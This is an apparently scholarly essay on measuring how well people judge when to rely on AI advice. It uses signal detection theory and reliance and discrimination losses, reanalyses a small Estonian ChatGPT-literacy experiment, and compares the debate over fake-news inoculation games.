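Suppose a class and an AI disagree on 100 two-option questions. The AI is right on 90% of the 50 questions about well-documented facts, but on only 30% of the 50 about recent events. Always following the AI gives 60 right answers and never following it gives 40, so the baseline is 60. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on all the well-documented facts and none of the recent events. That gives 80 right answers, so working together can add at most 20.

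| | AI followed on well-documented facts | AI followed on recent events | Right answers | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 64 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| After a general warning | 35 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 62 | 0 | 0.9 |
| After a lesson on what the AI gets wrong | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 70 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Before any training, the students follow the AI 60 times. The best 60 times to follow it would be on all 50 well-documented facts and 10 recent events, which would give 76 right answers. Their reliance loss is (80 − 76)/20 = 0.2, and their discrimination loss is (76 − 64)/20 = 0.6.

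The warning brings the class to the ideal reliance level of 50% and removes its reliance loss, but the students get two fewer answers right. Following the AI half the time is ideal only if students follow it in the cases where they should. The lesson leaves the reliance level at 60%, but the students get six more answers right.

Discrimination loss rises after the warning even though the students tell the two kinds of question apart about as well as before. If following the AI on a well-documented fact counts as a hit and following it on a recent event as a false alarm, d′ is about 1.1 before the warning and 1.05 after it. Discrimination loss isn't a substitute for d′ because it also depends on how often people follow the AI. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that measures to reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

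The losses also depend on the payoffs researchers choose. Guo and colleagues point out that participants may weigh outcomes differently, for example because working out their own answer takes effort. People who seem to rely too much on an AI may be making a reasonable trade between accuracy and time.

### How researchers estimate the losses

For each decision, researchers need the question, its correct answer, the person's own answer, the AI's answer and the final decision. They can then calculate the baseline by scoring everyone as if they had always followed the AI, then as if they had never followed it, and taking the higher average.

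To calculate the mis-reliant benchmark, researchers rank each participant's questions by how much better the AI's answer is expected to be than the participant's own. They then calculate the payoff if the participant had followed the AI the same number of times, but on the highest-ranked questions. Repeating the calculations on random samples of the data shows how uncertain the results are.

The hard part is estimating how likely each answer was to be right. If there are only a few kinds of case, researchers can count how often the AI and the participants were right on each. But every hotel review or exam question is different. If researchers treat each as its own kind, the data contain a single correct answer for it, so the ideal decision-maker always knows whether the AI is right. Guo and colleagues call this overfitting and treat the result as an upper bound on the benchmark. For a lower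 bound, they group similar cases and calculate the best choice for each group. They choose the number of groups by checking how well the estimated payoffs generalize to data left out of the grouping.

Overfitting can change the conclusion as well as the size of the losses. On the overfitted benchmark, the ideal decision-maker in the example would get all 100 questions right by following the AI on exactly the 60 it gets right. Before the warning, the class also follows the AI 60 times, so its reliance loss would be 0 instead of 0.2, and its discrimination loss would be 0.9 instead of 0.6. After the warning, discrimination loss would appear to fall from 0.9 to 0.7, but on the true benchmark it rises from 0.6 to 0.9. Some of the loss on the overfitted benchmark comes from errors nobody could have predicted from the information available.

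### Three experiments analysed again

Guo and colleagues applied their framework to three published experiments, which tested ways of presenting AI recommendations or explanations, not AI education. The experiments can show where people lose payoff, but not whether a lesson would help them recover it. The main analyses use the overfitted benchmark, and Guo and colleagues report that their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases. They present the losses in charts without stating the values.

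In the first experiment, by Lai and Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Guo and colleagues analysed the five conditions in which people saw the AI's verdict. One group saw only the verdict, and each of the other four also saw one addition: example reviews, a heatmap highlighting words in the review, a random heatmap, or the AI's accuracy. Lai and Tan found that people shown the accuracy accepted the most verdicts and performed best.

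In every condition, participants did worse than they would have by always following the AI. Even the ideal decision-maker gained little from having the participants' own answers in addition to the AI's. Relying on the AI more in general could therefore have helped these participants, even if they got no better at judging when to rely on it. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying whether people and AI can do better together. Both losses are also divided by the small possible gain, so small errors in estimating that gain can change them a great deal.

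People who saw the AI's accuracy had about the same reliance loss as those who saw the real heatmap, but less discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure helped people recognise when the AI was more likely to be right than they were. But a single accuracy figure can't identify which verdicts are wrong, and discrimination loss also depends on how often people follow the AI. The difference therefore doesn't show that people got better at spotting wrong verdicts.

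In the second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered four-option questions from a law school admission test with an AI about as accurate as they were. Some saw only its recommendation, and others also saw explanations of one or two of its most likely answers. Participants working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations didn't improve overall performance further. The explanations helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, so Bansal and colleagues suspected that they led people to rely on the AI too much.

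Guo and colleagues agree that, by their own definition, people relied on the AI too much in every condition. But the reliance loss was very small, and most of the lost payoff came from following the AI on the wrong cases. They recommend designing explanations that help people tell when the AI is likely to succeed or fail, instead of adjusting people's overall trust. Because overfitting can make reliance loss look like discrimination loss, this conclusion depends heavily on the check with grouped cases, which gave the same result.

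Relying on AI somewhat too much may do little harm. When a person starts to follow the AI slightly too often, the extra cases can be ones where both are about equally likely to be right. On a four-option question, both may also be wrong, so choosing between their answers makes no difference. The signal detection model gives a similar result. If d′ is 1 and half the AI's answers are correct, moving c from its best value of 0 to 0.2 lowers the share of right decisions only from 69.1% to 68.8%. Raising d′ from 1 to 1.2 while c stays at 0 would increase it to 72.6%.

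In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people read profiles of criminal defendants and predicted whether each would be arrested again. One group saw the AI's prediction straight away, while the other made a prediction before seeing the AI's and could then revise it. Everyone gave both a probability and a yes-or-no answer. Accuracy did not clearly differ between the groups.

Guo and colleagues found that people who answered first had less reliance loss but slightly more discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought the amount of reliance closer to the ideal without helping people choose when to follow the AI. One sentence in the appendix reports the opposite result for reliance loss, but the main text and chart both show that it was lower.

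They also conclude that people did better at giving probabilities than at giving yes-or-no answers. The scoring rule may explain part of this. It subtracts the squared error from 1, so someone who always answers 50% scores 0.75, while someone who guesses yes or no at random averages 0.5.

Schoeffer and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an image classification experiment by Tejeda and colleagues. People who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation followed it less often, which brought their reliance closer to the AI's accuracy of 59.1%, but their final answers were less accurate. A study of AI education that tests students both with and without answering first, as the specimen design does, may therefore find that the same students rely on AI to different degrees. It should compare trained and untrained groups separately on each test.

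## Testing the change, with a school experiment on ChatGPT as the example

Researchers who record how often people accept correct and incorrect AI answers can still draw the wrong conclusion about discrimination if they test each rate separately but don't test whether one changed more than the other. An experiment with 36 Estonian students shows this problem, and its published averages are detailed enough to reanalyse.

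### Eight puzzles and a four-minute text

Puppart and Aru (2025) tested whether a short text about ChatGPT would make final-year school students less likely to accept the chatbot's mistakes (*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*). They randomly assigned students to read either the full text or only its introduction. After exclusions, 19 students remained in the full-text group and 17 in the introduction group.

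The introduction described what ChatGPT is good at. The full text also explained that ChatGPT works by predicting the next word, and it covered how to write prompts and what kinds of mistakes to expect. It showed screenshots of invented facts and failed logic problems, and warned that ChatGPT sounds confident even when it is wrong. It advised readers to ask a question several times, ask for the reasoning, and check facts elsewhere. On average, students spent 4.3 minutes on the full text and 0.9 minutes on the introduction.

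Everyone then worked through eight puzzles from a maths competition for younger pupils. A screenshot of ChatGPT's solution appeared under each puzzle. Four of the solutions were correct and four were wrong. Students decided whether to use each solution, and those who said no chose from four other answers. Puppart and Aru had picked wrong solutions that looked convincing at first but contained errors a careful reader could find. In one, ChatGPT calculated that an object weighed −200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students accepted its answer.

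| | Full text | Introduction only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect answers accepted (over-reliance) | 48.7% | 55.9% | −7.2 points (p = .236) |
| Correct answers rejected (under-reliance) | 36.8% | 19.1% | +17.7 points (p = .025) |
| Correct answers accepted | 63.2% | 80.9% | −17.7 points |
| d′ (calculated from the group averages) | 0.37 | 0.73 | −0.36 |
| c (calculated from the group averages) | −0.15 | −0.51 | +0.36 |

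Puppart and Aru conclude that the text did not significantly reduce over-reliance and instead made students ignore more correct answers. They did not calculate d′ or c, so the values in the table come from applying the signal detection formulas to their group averages. Students who read the full text accepted fewer answers, both correct and incorrect, and their estimated discrimination was about half that of the other group.

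One would expect this text to make students more cautious, because it told them that ChatGPT makes mistakes in maths and logic and that those mistakes are hard to predict. Most of its advice was no help in the test, because students saw fixed screenshots and couldn't ask ChatGPT again or improve the prompt. The experiment had no group that read only a one-sentence warning, so it can't show whether the rest of the text mattered. Lower discrimination would be more surprising, and more worrying for schools.

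### Is the fall in discrimination real?

The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers was 14.5 points with the full text and 25.0 points without it, a difference of 10.5 points. To judge whether that difference could be due to chance, we need its standard error, which is roughly how much the estimate would typically vary if different students had taken part.

Puppart and Aru give the standard deviation of students' scores for each rate. With the full text, it was 24.1 points for correct answers and 24.3 for incorrect ones. With the introduction only, it was 20.8 and 33.7. If a student's two rates are independent of each other, then:

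standard error² = (24.1² + 24.3²)/19 + (20.8² + 33.7²)/17 ≈ 154

The standard error is therefore about 12.4 points, which is larger than the change itself. A 95% confidence interval runs from a gap 36 points smaller to a gap 15 points larger (p ≈ .40). The change in d′ is similarly uncertain, with an estimate of −0.36 and an interval from about −1.0 to +0.3.

Students who accept many correct answers may also accept many incorrect ones, in which case subtracting one rate from the other would cancel some of the variation between students. Puppart and Aru don't report the correlation between the two rates, but it would have to be about 0.88 in both groups for the smaller gap to be statistically significant. That is very unlikely with four puzzles of each kind. If every student who read the full text had the same 63% chance of accepting each correct answer, luck alone would produce a standard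 deviation of 24.1 points, exactly the figure reported. The spread is close to what luck would produce in three of the four cases, so any stable differences between students that could make the two rates correlate are probably small.

Another way to check is to ask what would have happened if the text had changed only response bias. Suppose both groups had a d′ of 0.55, halfway between the two estimates, and differed only in c:

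| | Answers accepted | Expected if only response bias differed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, introduction only | 55 of 68 | 53 |
| Incorrect, introduction only | 38 of 68 | 40 |
| Correct, full text | 48 of 76 | 51 |
| Incorrect, full text | 37 of 76 | 34 |

The results differ from this prediction by two or three answers in each row. The experiment gives no sign that the text improved discrimination, but it doesn't establish that the text made it worse.

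### One significant result and one that is not

Puppart and Aru rejected the explanation that reading about ChatGPT's flaws had put students off its answers in general, because a general aversion should have reduced over-reliance too. But over-reliance did fall, by 7.2 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 13, which includes a fall of 17.7 points, the same as the fall in acceptance of correct answers.

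In *Gümnaasiumiõpilaste liigne tuginemine ChatGPT valedele soovitustele*, a thesis on the same data, Puppart (2025) suggests that students adopted a rule such as "if you don't know, don't trust", and that this affected their acceptance of both correct and incorrect answers. The later paper rejects this explanation, although the averages fit it well.

The later paper mistakenly treats a non-significant change as no change, and then compares it with a significant one. The statistician Andrew Gelman described this mistake in a blog post, *the difference* (2005). When one effect is statistically significant and another isn't, the difference between them may not be statistically significant.

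A later post on Gelman's blog, *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), shows that two p-values can be far apart without indicating a real difference between the results. Suppose two identical experiments give p-values of 0.2 and 0.005. Most researchers would dismiss the first result and call the second strong evidence. But the estimates are 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero, so they are 1.53 standard errors apart. Because both estimates are uncertain, the standard error of their difference is √2 times that of each estimate. The difference is therefore about 1.1 of its own standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.28.

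Separate tests can mislead in the other direction too. *Are differences between groups different at different occasions?* gives two worked examples that compare two groups at two times. In one, the separate tests give p = .037 and p = .116, although the data suggest that the groups differ by about the same amount each time. In the other, the tests give p = .908 and p = .174, so neither is significant, although the data suggest that the difference between the groups changed.

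The correct approach is to test the interaction, which is the difference between the two changes, but many researchers don't. *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* (Olivier, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 articles whose titles claimed that something affected males and females differently. In 111 of them, the researchers had tested each sex separately and treated a difference in p-values as a difference between the sexes. Only 48 articles contained appropriate evidence for the claim, and in 18 the researchers had tested the interaction and found it was not significant. Studies of AI education make the same mistake when they test correct and incorrect answers separately and infer a change in discrimination from the difference in p-values.

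The p-values for over-reliance and under-reliance in the Estonian experiment also aren't comparable, because one is one-sided and the other is two-sided. For over-reliance, Puppart and Aru report t(28.78) = −0.73 and p = .236, which is correct for a test that looks for a change in one direction only. A two-sided test, which looks for a change in either direction, would give about .47. For under-reliance, they report t(34) = 2.35 and p = .025, which is the two-sided value. The paper doesn't mention a one-sided test, but the thesis predicted that the text would reduce over-reliance, which may explain the choice. With two-sided tests for both, the under-reliance result is still significant and the over-reliance result still isn't. The p-values are then further apart, at .025 and .47, but the evidence that the two changes differ is just as weak.

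### A model of every decision

Group averages are enough for a rough check, but a full analysis would use each decision to accept or reject an answer. A suitable method is probit regression, which predicts the chance of a yes-or-no outcome using the same bell curve as signal detection theory:

chance of accepting = Φ(b₀ + b₁C + b₂T + b₃CT + person terms + item terms)

Φ reverses the function z, turning a point on the standard bell curve back into a share. C is ½ if the AI's answer is correct and −½ if it is incorrect. T is 1 if the person had the training and 0 if not. For untrained people, the model gives z(H) = b₀ + b₁/2 and z(F) = b₀ − b₁/2. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) leaves b₁, so b₁ is untrained people's d′. The average of z(H) and z(F) is b₀, which equals −c. The same steps for trained people show what b₂ and b₃ measure.

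| Coefficient | What it measures | Value from the Estonian averages |
|---|---|---|
| b₀ | Untrained people's readiness to accept (−c) | 0.51 |
| b₁ | Untrained people's discrimination (d′) | 0.73 |
| b₂ | Change in readiness to accept with training | −0.36 |
| b₃ | Change in discrimination with training | −0.36 |

The interaction, b₃, is the coefficient that matters for AI education, because it measures the change in students' discrimination. In this experiment, b₂ and b₃ are the same size, but the standard error is about 0.17 for b₂ and 0.34 for b₃. The evidence that students became more cautious is therefore borderline (p ≈ .04), and the evidence that their discrimination changed is weak (p ≈ .29). If students' two acceptance rates are positively correlated, the evidence for greater caution is weaker than its p-value indicates.

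What b₂ measures depends on how researchers code C. Many statistics programs code incorrect answers as 0 and correct ones as 1 by default. Then b₂ is the training's effect on acceptance of incorrect answers alone, which is −0.18 here, not the overall change in caution. The interaction is the same with either coding. *Best practices to promote rigor and reproducibility* describes a related confusion in medical research, where people mistake an overall difference between the sexes for a difference in how they respond to treatment. Similarly, in a study of AI education, even when b₂ measures the overall change, it can show that trained people accept fewer answers, but not that they choose better.

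The person terms let people differ both in how readily they accept answers in general and in how well they tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Without these terms, the model would treat eight decisions by one student as if eight different students had made them, and the standard errors could be wrong.

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, used a Bayesian model with a similar structure for a task in which people classified images with AI advice. They estimated d′ and c for each person, assuming that the people in each condition came from a common distribution. Such models pull extreme estimates toward the group average, most strongly for people who made few decisions. Peters and Scharlau's d′ measured how well people classified the images, so researchers studying reliance would need to treat correct advice as the signal instead.

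The item terms allow for differences between answers, which is important here because the four correct answers weren't equally convincing. Of the 36 students, 16 rejected one, 15 rejected another, and 5 rejected each of the other two. If the test had used only the two most often rejected correct answers with the four incorrect ones, d′ across all the students would have been about 0.1. With only the other two correct answers, it would have been about 1.0. Neither figure is much evidence of how well students judge ChatGPT's answers in general.

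These differences largely cancel when researchers compare two groups that saw the same answers, but the lesson may work better for some answers than for others. For example, a tip about checking units might expose only one of the errors. The statistical model should therefore let the effect of training vary between answers. Four correct and four incorrect answers are too few to estimate that variation well.

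### Why the scale matters

Whether an interaction appears can depend on the scale. The warning described earlier lowered acceptance from 69% and 31% to 31% and 7%, which shrank the gap from 38 to 24 percentage points but left d′ unchanged. An ordinary regression on the acceptance rates would therefore show an interaction, while a probit regression would not.

Logistic regression, which is more common than probit regression, uses odds instead. The odds of accepting a correct answer were about 5 times the odds of accepting an incorrect one before the warning, and about 6 times afterward. In a large enough study, a logistic regression could therefore show improved discrimination when the signal detection model shows none. The two regressions usually agree closely, but they can differ when a lesson makes acceptance rates very low or very high.

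The choice of scale doesn't affect the direction of the interaction if trained people accept more correct answers and fewer incorrect ones. It can if both rates move the same way. Both did in Estonia, but the estimate still decreased on all three scales, and the result wasn't statistically significant on any of them. Researchers should choose the scale before seeing the data and also report the acceptance rates, so readers can check whether the conclusion depends on the scale.

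### Finding out in advance whether a study is large enough

A study's power is its chance of detecting a real effect. The standard errors above imply that the Estonian experiment had little power to detect a change in discrimination. If the text had raised d′ by 0.5, a large improvement, a study of this size would have found a statistically significant change only about 30% of the time. The rise would have had to be more than 0.9 for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. To detect a rise of 0.2 with the same eight puzzles, researchers would need about 400 students in each group, even if the lesson worked equally well on every puzzle.

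An interaction is especially hard to detect when a lesson mostly changes caution. Suppose a lesson lowers acceptance of incorrect answers by 15 points and of correct answers by 5. Average acceptance falls by 10 points, and the gap between the two rates grows by 10 points. But in the Estonian data, the standard error is twice as large for the gap as for the average (12.4 points against 6.2), so researchers would be much more likely to detect the fall in average acceptance, which reflects caution, than the wider gap, which reflects learning. *Unbalanced 2 x 2 Factorial Designs and the Interaction Effect* reports simulations in which researchers would have detected each of two main effects about 90% of the time, but an equally strong interaction only about 20% of the time, partly because the coding counted some of the interaction as main effects.

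Formulas for power rarely cover models with differences between both people and items. Simulation does, because researchers can invent data with any structure they expect and see how often their planned analysis gives the right answer:

1. Choose plausible values for d′ and c without training, and for the changes that the training might cause. A pilot study or earlier experiment can suggest them.
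2. Invent a group of people who differ in discrimination and caution, and a set of answers that differ in how convincing they are.
3. Use the model to calculate each person's chance of accepting each answer, and draw a decision at random with that chance.
4. Fit the planned regression to the invented decisions and record whether the interaction is significant.
5. Repeat this at least 1,000 times. The share of significant results is the power, and with 1,000 repeats a power of 80% is accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points.

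Researchers can then vary the numbers of people and answers to see how much a small set of answers limits the study. Suppose the effect of a lesson varies between answers with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the d′ scale. With four correct and four incorrect answers, this variation alone gives the change in d′ a standard error of about 0.21, however many students take part. With 60 of each, the standard error from this variation is about 0.05.

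Researchers can also check their analysis by simulating a warning that changes only caution. A sound analysis should wrongly find a change in discrimination about 5% of the time, the error rate they have accepted. An analysis that uses the log-linear correction for extreme scores, described earlier, can fail this check. On a test with 12 answers of each kind, the correction made a strong warning appear to lower d′ by about 0.1. With groups of 200 students, as in the specimen design, that would produce a false finding about 30% of the time.

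If a study turns out too small, researchers should still test the interaction, as *Best practices to promote rigor and reproducibility* recommends. They should report the interaction's size as well as its p-value, because even a large interaction may not be statistically significant in a very small study.

### Showing that nothing changed

Some of the most useful claims about AI education are that something did not change. For example, a researcher may want to show that a lesson reduces over-reliance without making people reject more correct answers, or that a warning has no effect on discrimination. A non-significant result can't establish either claim, because it may only mean that the study was small.

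In Puppart's thesis, the text counted as effective only if it significantly reduced over-reliance and did not lead students to ignore significantly more correct answers. The second requirement is a sensible guard against mistaking caution for learning, but it is easier to meet in a smaller study. With only ten students, the experiment would probably have met it even if the text had done as much harm as it appeared to do.

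In an equivalence test, researchers first decide how large a change would have to be to matter, such as 10 percentage points. They conclude that there was no meaningful change only if the data rule out a change of that size in either direction. To do this, they check whether a 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −10 and +10 points. The interval is 90% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate. If only harm matters, researchers can use a non-inferiority test, which checks just one of the two limits.

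In the Estonian experiment, the 90% interval for the text's effect on over-reliance runs from a fall of 24 points to a rise of 10. As Puppart and Aru acknowledge, the experiment didn't show that the text reduced over-reliance. But it also doesn't support the title's flat statement that the text "does not reduce" it, because the data don't rule out a fall of 20 points, which would have been a considerable success.

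Puppart and Aru add that a larger study would probably not find a large effect. They estimate a fall of 0.25 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from a fall of about 0.9 to a rise of about 0.4. The guidelines they use count 0.8 as large, so the data don't quite rule out a large effect. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a 10-point change in over-reliance with four wrong answers per student, they would have needed about 145 students in each group, assuming the text really had no effect.

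The specimen design is better suited to such claims. If its researchers count a difference in d′ of less than 0.2 as "about the same" and the warning has no effect on d′, groups of 200 would give them a 77% chance of showing that the groups are about the same. For the five-point margin on acceptance of correct answers, the chance of success is about 80% if the error lesson has no effect on acceptance and students' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points.

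Researchers should justify these margins by what would matter to learners. If they set the margins after seeing the results, they could always choose ones just wide enough to succeed.

### What researchers need to publish

Puppart and Aru published more than many researchers do, including both texts, all eight puzzles, the averages and standard deviations for each group, and the number of students who accepted each answer. From these, readers can work out the exact acceptance counts for each group. They don't have the number of correct and incorrect answers each student accepted, which would let them use a direct calculation instead of assuming independence. They also can't tell whether the text affected some puzzles more than others, because the counts for each puzzle combine the two groups.

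A file with one row for each decision would solve both problems. For this experiment, it would have had only 288 rows. Each row needs:

- an anonymous code for the person, and the group to which the researchers assigned them
- a code for the question, and whether the AI's answer was correct
- whether the person accepted the answer, along with any confidence rating
- the person's first answer, if the study asked for one, the AI's answer and the final answer
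- the position of the question in the test, and the time the person took
- whether the lesson covered that kind of error
- whether the researchers excluded the person from the analysis, and why

The last item matters because excluding participants can undo random assignment. Puppart and Aru left out five students who read the full text in less than 30 seconds. They mention no minimum time for the introduction, so they may have removed hurried students from only one group. Students who spent longer on incorrect answers tended to accept fewer of them (rank correlation −0.41), and those who spent longer on correct answers tended to reject more of them (0.35). If people who rush through a text also rush through puzzles, excluding them from one group could make that group look more cautious even if the text had no effect. The full data would let readers repeat the analysis with everyone included.

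Those correlations also show why readers need the data on individual decisions. Puppart and Aru take the first as a sign that students accept errors because they think quickly. But slower students also rejected more correct answers, so they may have been more cautious rather than more discerning. Puppart's thesis suggests that able students may instead have recognised the correct solutions quickly because those puzzles were easy for them. A regression that included decision time, whether the answer was correct, and the interaction between the two could test whether slower students were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

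Publishing the analysis code would show how researchers coded each variable, whether each test was one-sided, and how they handled missing or extreme scores. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) have released anonymised data and analysis code for *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, a school study of an AI literacy workshop.

When a school won't let researchers share individual data, even without names, a small table for each group can preserve most of what a reanalysis needs. With four correct and four incorrect answers, the rows would show how many correct answers a student accepted, from 0 to 4, and the columns how many incorrect ones. Each cell would contain the number of students with that combination. Readers could calculate the change in the gap and its standard error from the 25 cells in each table. A second table, showing how many students in each group accepted each answer,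 would let them check whether one or two answers were responsible for the result. In small groups, researchers may have to combine some cells so that nobody can identify a student.

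## How reanalysis changed the verdict on misinformation training

Researchers who teach people to spot fake news face the same measurement problem as researchers who study AI education. At first they judged their training mostly by whether people rated false headlines lower afterward. When other researchers also looked at the ratings of true headlines, they found that much of the apparent improvement was suspicion of headlines in general. Supporters of the training have since replied with a much larger analysis that reaches the opposite conclusion.

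### Games about fake news

Bad News is a free browser game, lasting about 15 minutes, in which players act as fake news creators and try to gain followers without losing credibility. They use six techniques, including emotional language, conspiracy theories and impersonation. Go Viral! is a similar five-minute game about COVID-19. Both games apply inoculation theory, which holds that exposing people to a weakened form of manipulation helps them resist stronger forms later.

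In a typical study, people rate the reliability of headlines from 1 to 7, play the game, and then rate headlines again. Players tend to give false headlines lower ratings the second time, and researchers have taken this as evidence that the game works. Traberg, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2024) still described the game's success as players getting better at identifying misleading headlines as unreliable.

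Researchers paid less attention to true headlines than to false ones. In a 2020 study, people rated 3 true and 18 false headlines, but the researchers reported no results for the true ones. A 2021 study left them out of its main analysis. In that study's supplementary results, Maertens (2020) reports that 58 players' average rating of true headlines fell from 5.71 to 5.30. According to a footnote, this average is unreliable because it comes from so few headlines. The warning is fair, but it also means the study couldn't show that players still trusted true news.

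### The 2023 reanalysis

In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) looked for studies of such games that had ratings of both true and false headlines and raw data they could obtain. Five of 41 candidate papers qualified, and all five tested Go Viral! or Bad News.

They treated a true headline as the signal, so H and F are the shares of true and false headlines that people rated as true. They measured discrimination by the area under each person's ROC curve. To measure response bias, they used B″D:

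B″D = [(1 − H)(1 − F) − HF] / [(1 − H)(1 − F) + HF]

B″D runs from −1 for someone who calls everything true to 1 for someone who calls everything false. It is 0 for the class described earlier that accepted 69% of correct answers and 31% of incorrect ones, and it rises to 0.93 when the warning lowers those rates to 31% and 7%. Like the area, B″D doesn't assume bell curves of equal width.

The table shows the results for people who played one of the games. Where people took several tests afterward, the "after" columns give the average.

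| Study | People | Area before | Area after | B″D before | B″D after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News, 2019 | 13,564 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.09 | 0.04 |
| Bad News, 2020, with a Tetris control group | 96 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Bad News, 2020, headline set A | 480 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Bad News, 2020, headline set B | 480 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Bad News, 2021, first experiment | 58 | 0.88 | 0.88 | −0.16 | 0.14 |
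| Bad News, 2021, second experiment | 54 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Go Viral!, 2021, online survey | 1,771 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Go Viral!, 2021, with a Tetris control group | 151 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

B″D rose in every row, and the rise was statistically significant in all but set B. The area rose significantly in only three rows, and Modirrousta-Galian and Higham give reasons to doubt that the games improved discrimination in any of those three.

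In the 2019 study, the only two true headlines were that President Trump wanted a wall on the Mexican border and that Brexit would happen in 2019. Both stories had been widely covered, and participants rated them 6.10 out of 7 on average before playing, so the game was unlikely to make people doubt them. The researchers had invented the three false headlines, which were easier to doubt. General suspicion could therefore lower only the ratings of the false headlines and be mistaken for discernment.

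The 2020 study with the Tetris group used less famous true headlines than the 2019 study, such as one about low television ratings for the Super Bowl. People gave true headlines the top rating about 10% of the time, compared with 60% in the 2019 study. After playing Bad News, they trusted both true and false headlines less, and they did not get significantly better at telling them apart.

In the online survey of Go Viral! players, the area rose by only 0.01. In the other Go Viral! study, the area did not change immediately after the game but rose in a follow-up test a week later. The follow-up used different headlines, and the people who had played Tetris also improved on it, so the new headlines were probably easier to judge.

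Modirrousta-Galian and Higham conclude that when the true and false headlines were comparable, the games made people more suspicious of all news without making them better at telling true from false. The evidence that suspicion increased is strong, but a higher B″D doesn't always mean that people trust true news less. In the 2019 study, it rose because people accepted fewer false headlines, while their acceptance of true ones stayed about the same.

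The evidence that discrimination did not improve is weaker, because most of the samples were small. For the 96 players in the 2020 study, the 95% confidence interval for the change in area under the ROC curve runs from a fall of about 0.02 to a rise of about 0.055. A rise of 0.055 would be like raising d′ from 0.87 to 1.12, a worthwhile improvement.

The suspicion may also fade. In the first 2021 experiment, it was still present 13 weeks later, but people had taken several tests in between, which may have reminded them of the game. In the second, which had no such tests, it was no longer significant after nine weeks.

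### Replications with more true headlines

In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023) repeated the 2020 comparison with Tetris, using 8 true and 24 false tweets. Four teams of psychology students at a Canadian university each ran a version, with 353 participants in total.

All four teams reproduced the original result that playing Bad News lowered belief in false tweets. But players' belief in true tweets fell almost as much, by 0.51 standard deviations compared with 0.58 for false ones. The game had no detectable effect on the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well people tell true tweets from false ones, and the data were about eight times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one. B″D, a measure of response bias, rose much more among Bad News players than among Tetris players.

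In one team's data, belief fell significantly more for false tweets than for true ones (p = .04). If that team had worked alone, it might have reported that the game taught discernment. The difference was not significant in the other three teams' data or in the combined analysis.

Graham and colleagues' experiment is the best independent test of the game described here, because it had a control group and more true items than the earlier studies. Even with groups this large, the 95% interval for the difference in discrimination extends about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction, so the experiment is good evidence against a large improvement but not against a small one.

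### A test with Indian headlines

One study found a clear improvement even though its true headlines weren't obviously true. Iyengar and colleagues tested 1,002 adults recruited through Indian universities, and Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's reanalysis of the data found that discrimination rose by 0.45 standard deviations. However, everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterward. If the second set was easier, scores would have risen even if people had learned nothing.

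To test this, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, recruited 150 Indian nationals online and showed them the same headlines. Half the participants saw the two sets in the original order and half in the reverse order. The pre-registered study found no significant change in discrimination or response bias. The average area was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 afterward.

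These results cast doubt on the original improvement but don't show that the order of the headlines caused it. If the second set had been easier, people who saw the sets in the original order should have improved too, but they only became somewhat more suspicious. The results could also conflict because the headlines were older by then or because the participants came from an online panel instead of universities. Each test had only two true headlines, and there was no control group. With 150 people, the study could easily have missed a rise of 0.02 or 0.03 in the area, about what the reanalysis found in several of the earlier studies.

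### A reply based on 33 experiments

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues reanalysed 33 experiments with a total of 37,025 participants in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, published online in *Current Opinion in Psychology* in October 2025. They found that both games and videos consistently helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news without making them more suspicious overall. One of the co-authors, Sander van der Linden, helped create Bad News.

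The reanalysis used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates the effects in all the experiments together and allows them to differ. This is a better way to look for a small effect than testing each experiment separately and counting the significant results. According to Stafford's newsletter article about the dispute, *Helping people spot misinformation*, the analysis was preregistered, with open data and code. Stafford describes a graph in which the ROC curve for trained people lies further from chance than the curve for untrained people at every level of bias, which is the pattern researchers would expect from real learning.

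Stafford's main reservation is that all the data come from the research group's own studies. If those studies share a flaw, such as false headlines with unrealistically clear signs of manipulation, combining them will not remove it. People would then get better at judging those headlines, but might not get better at judging the news they actually read. Stafford therefore still has some doubt, but says the new analysis makes the training seem more likely to work.

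### Why the verdicts differ

Part of the disagreement about discrimination may come from sample size. Four of the experiments in the 2023 reanalysis had control groups that played Tetris. In all four, the area rose by 0.01 to 0.03 more among people who played the inoculation game than in the control group, a difference of roughly 0.04 to 0.13 in d′. None of these differences is convincing alone, and rounding could explain the smallest. But if the true effect is this small, separate tests will usually miss it and a large combined analysis can find it. With 37,025 people in two equal groups, even a difference of 0.03 standard deviations would usually be statistically significant.

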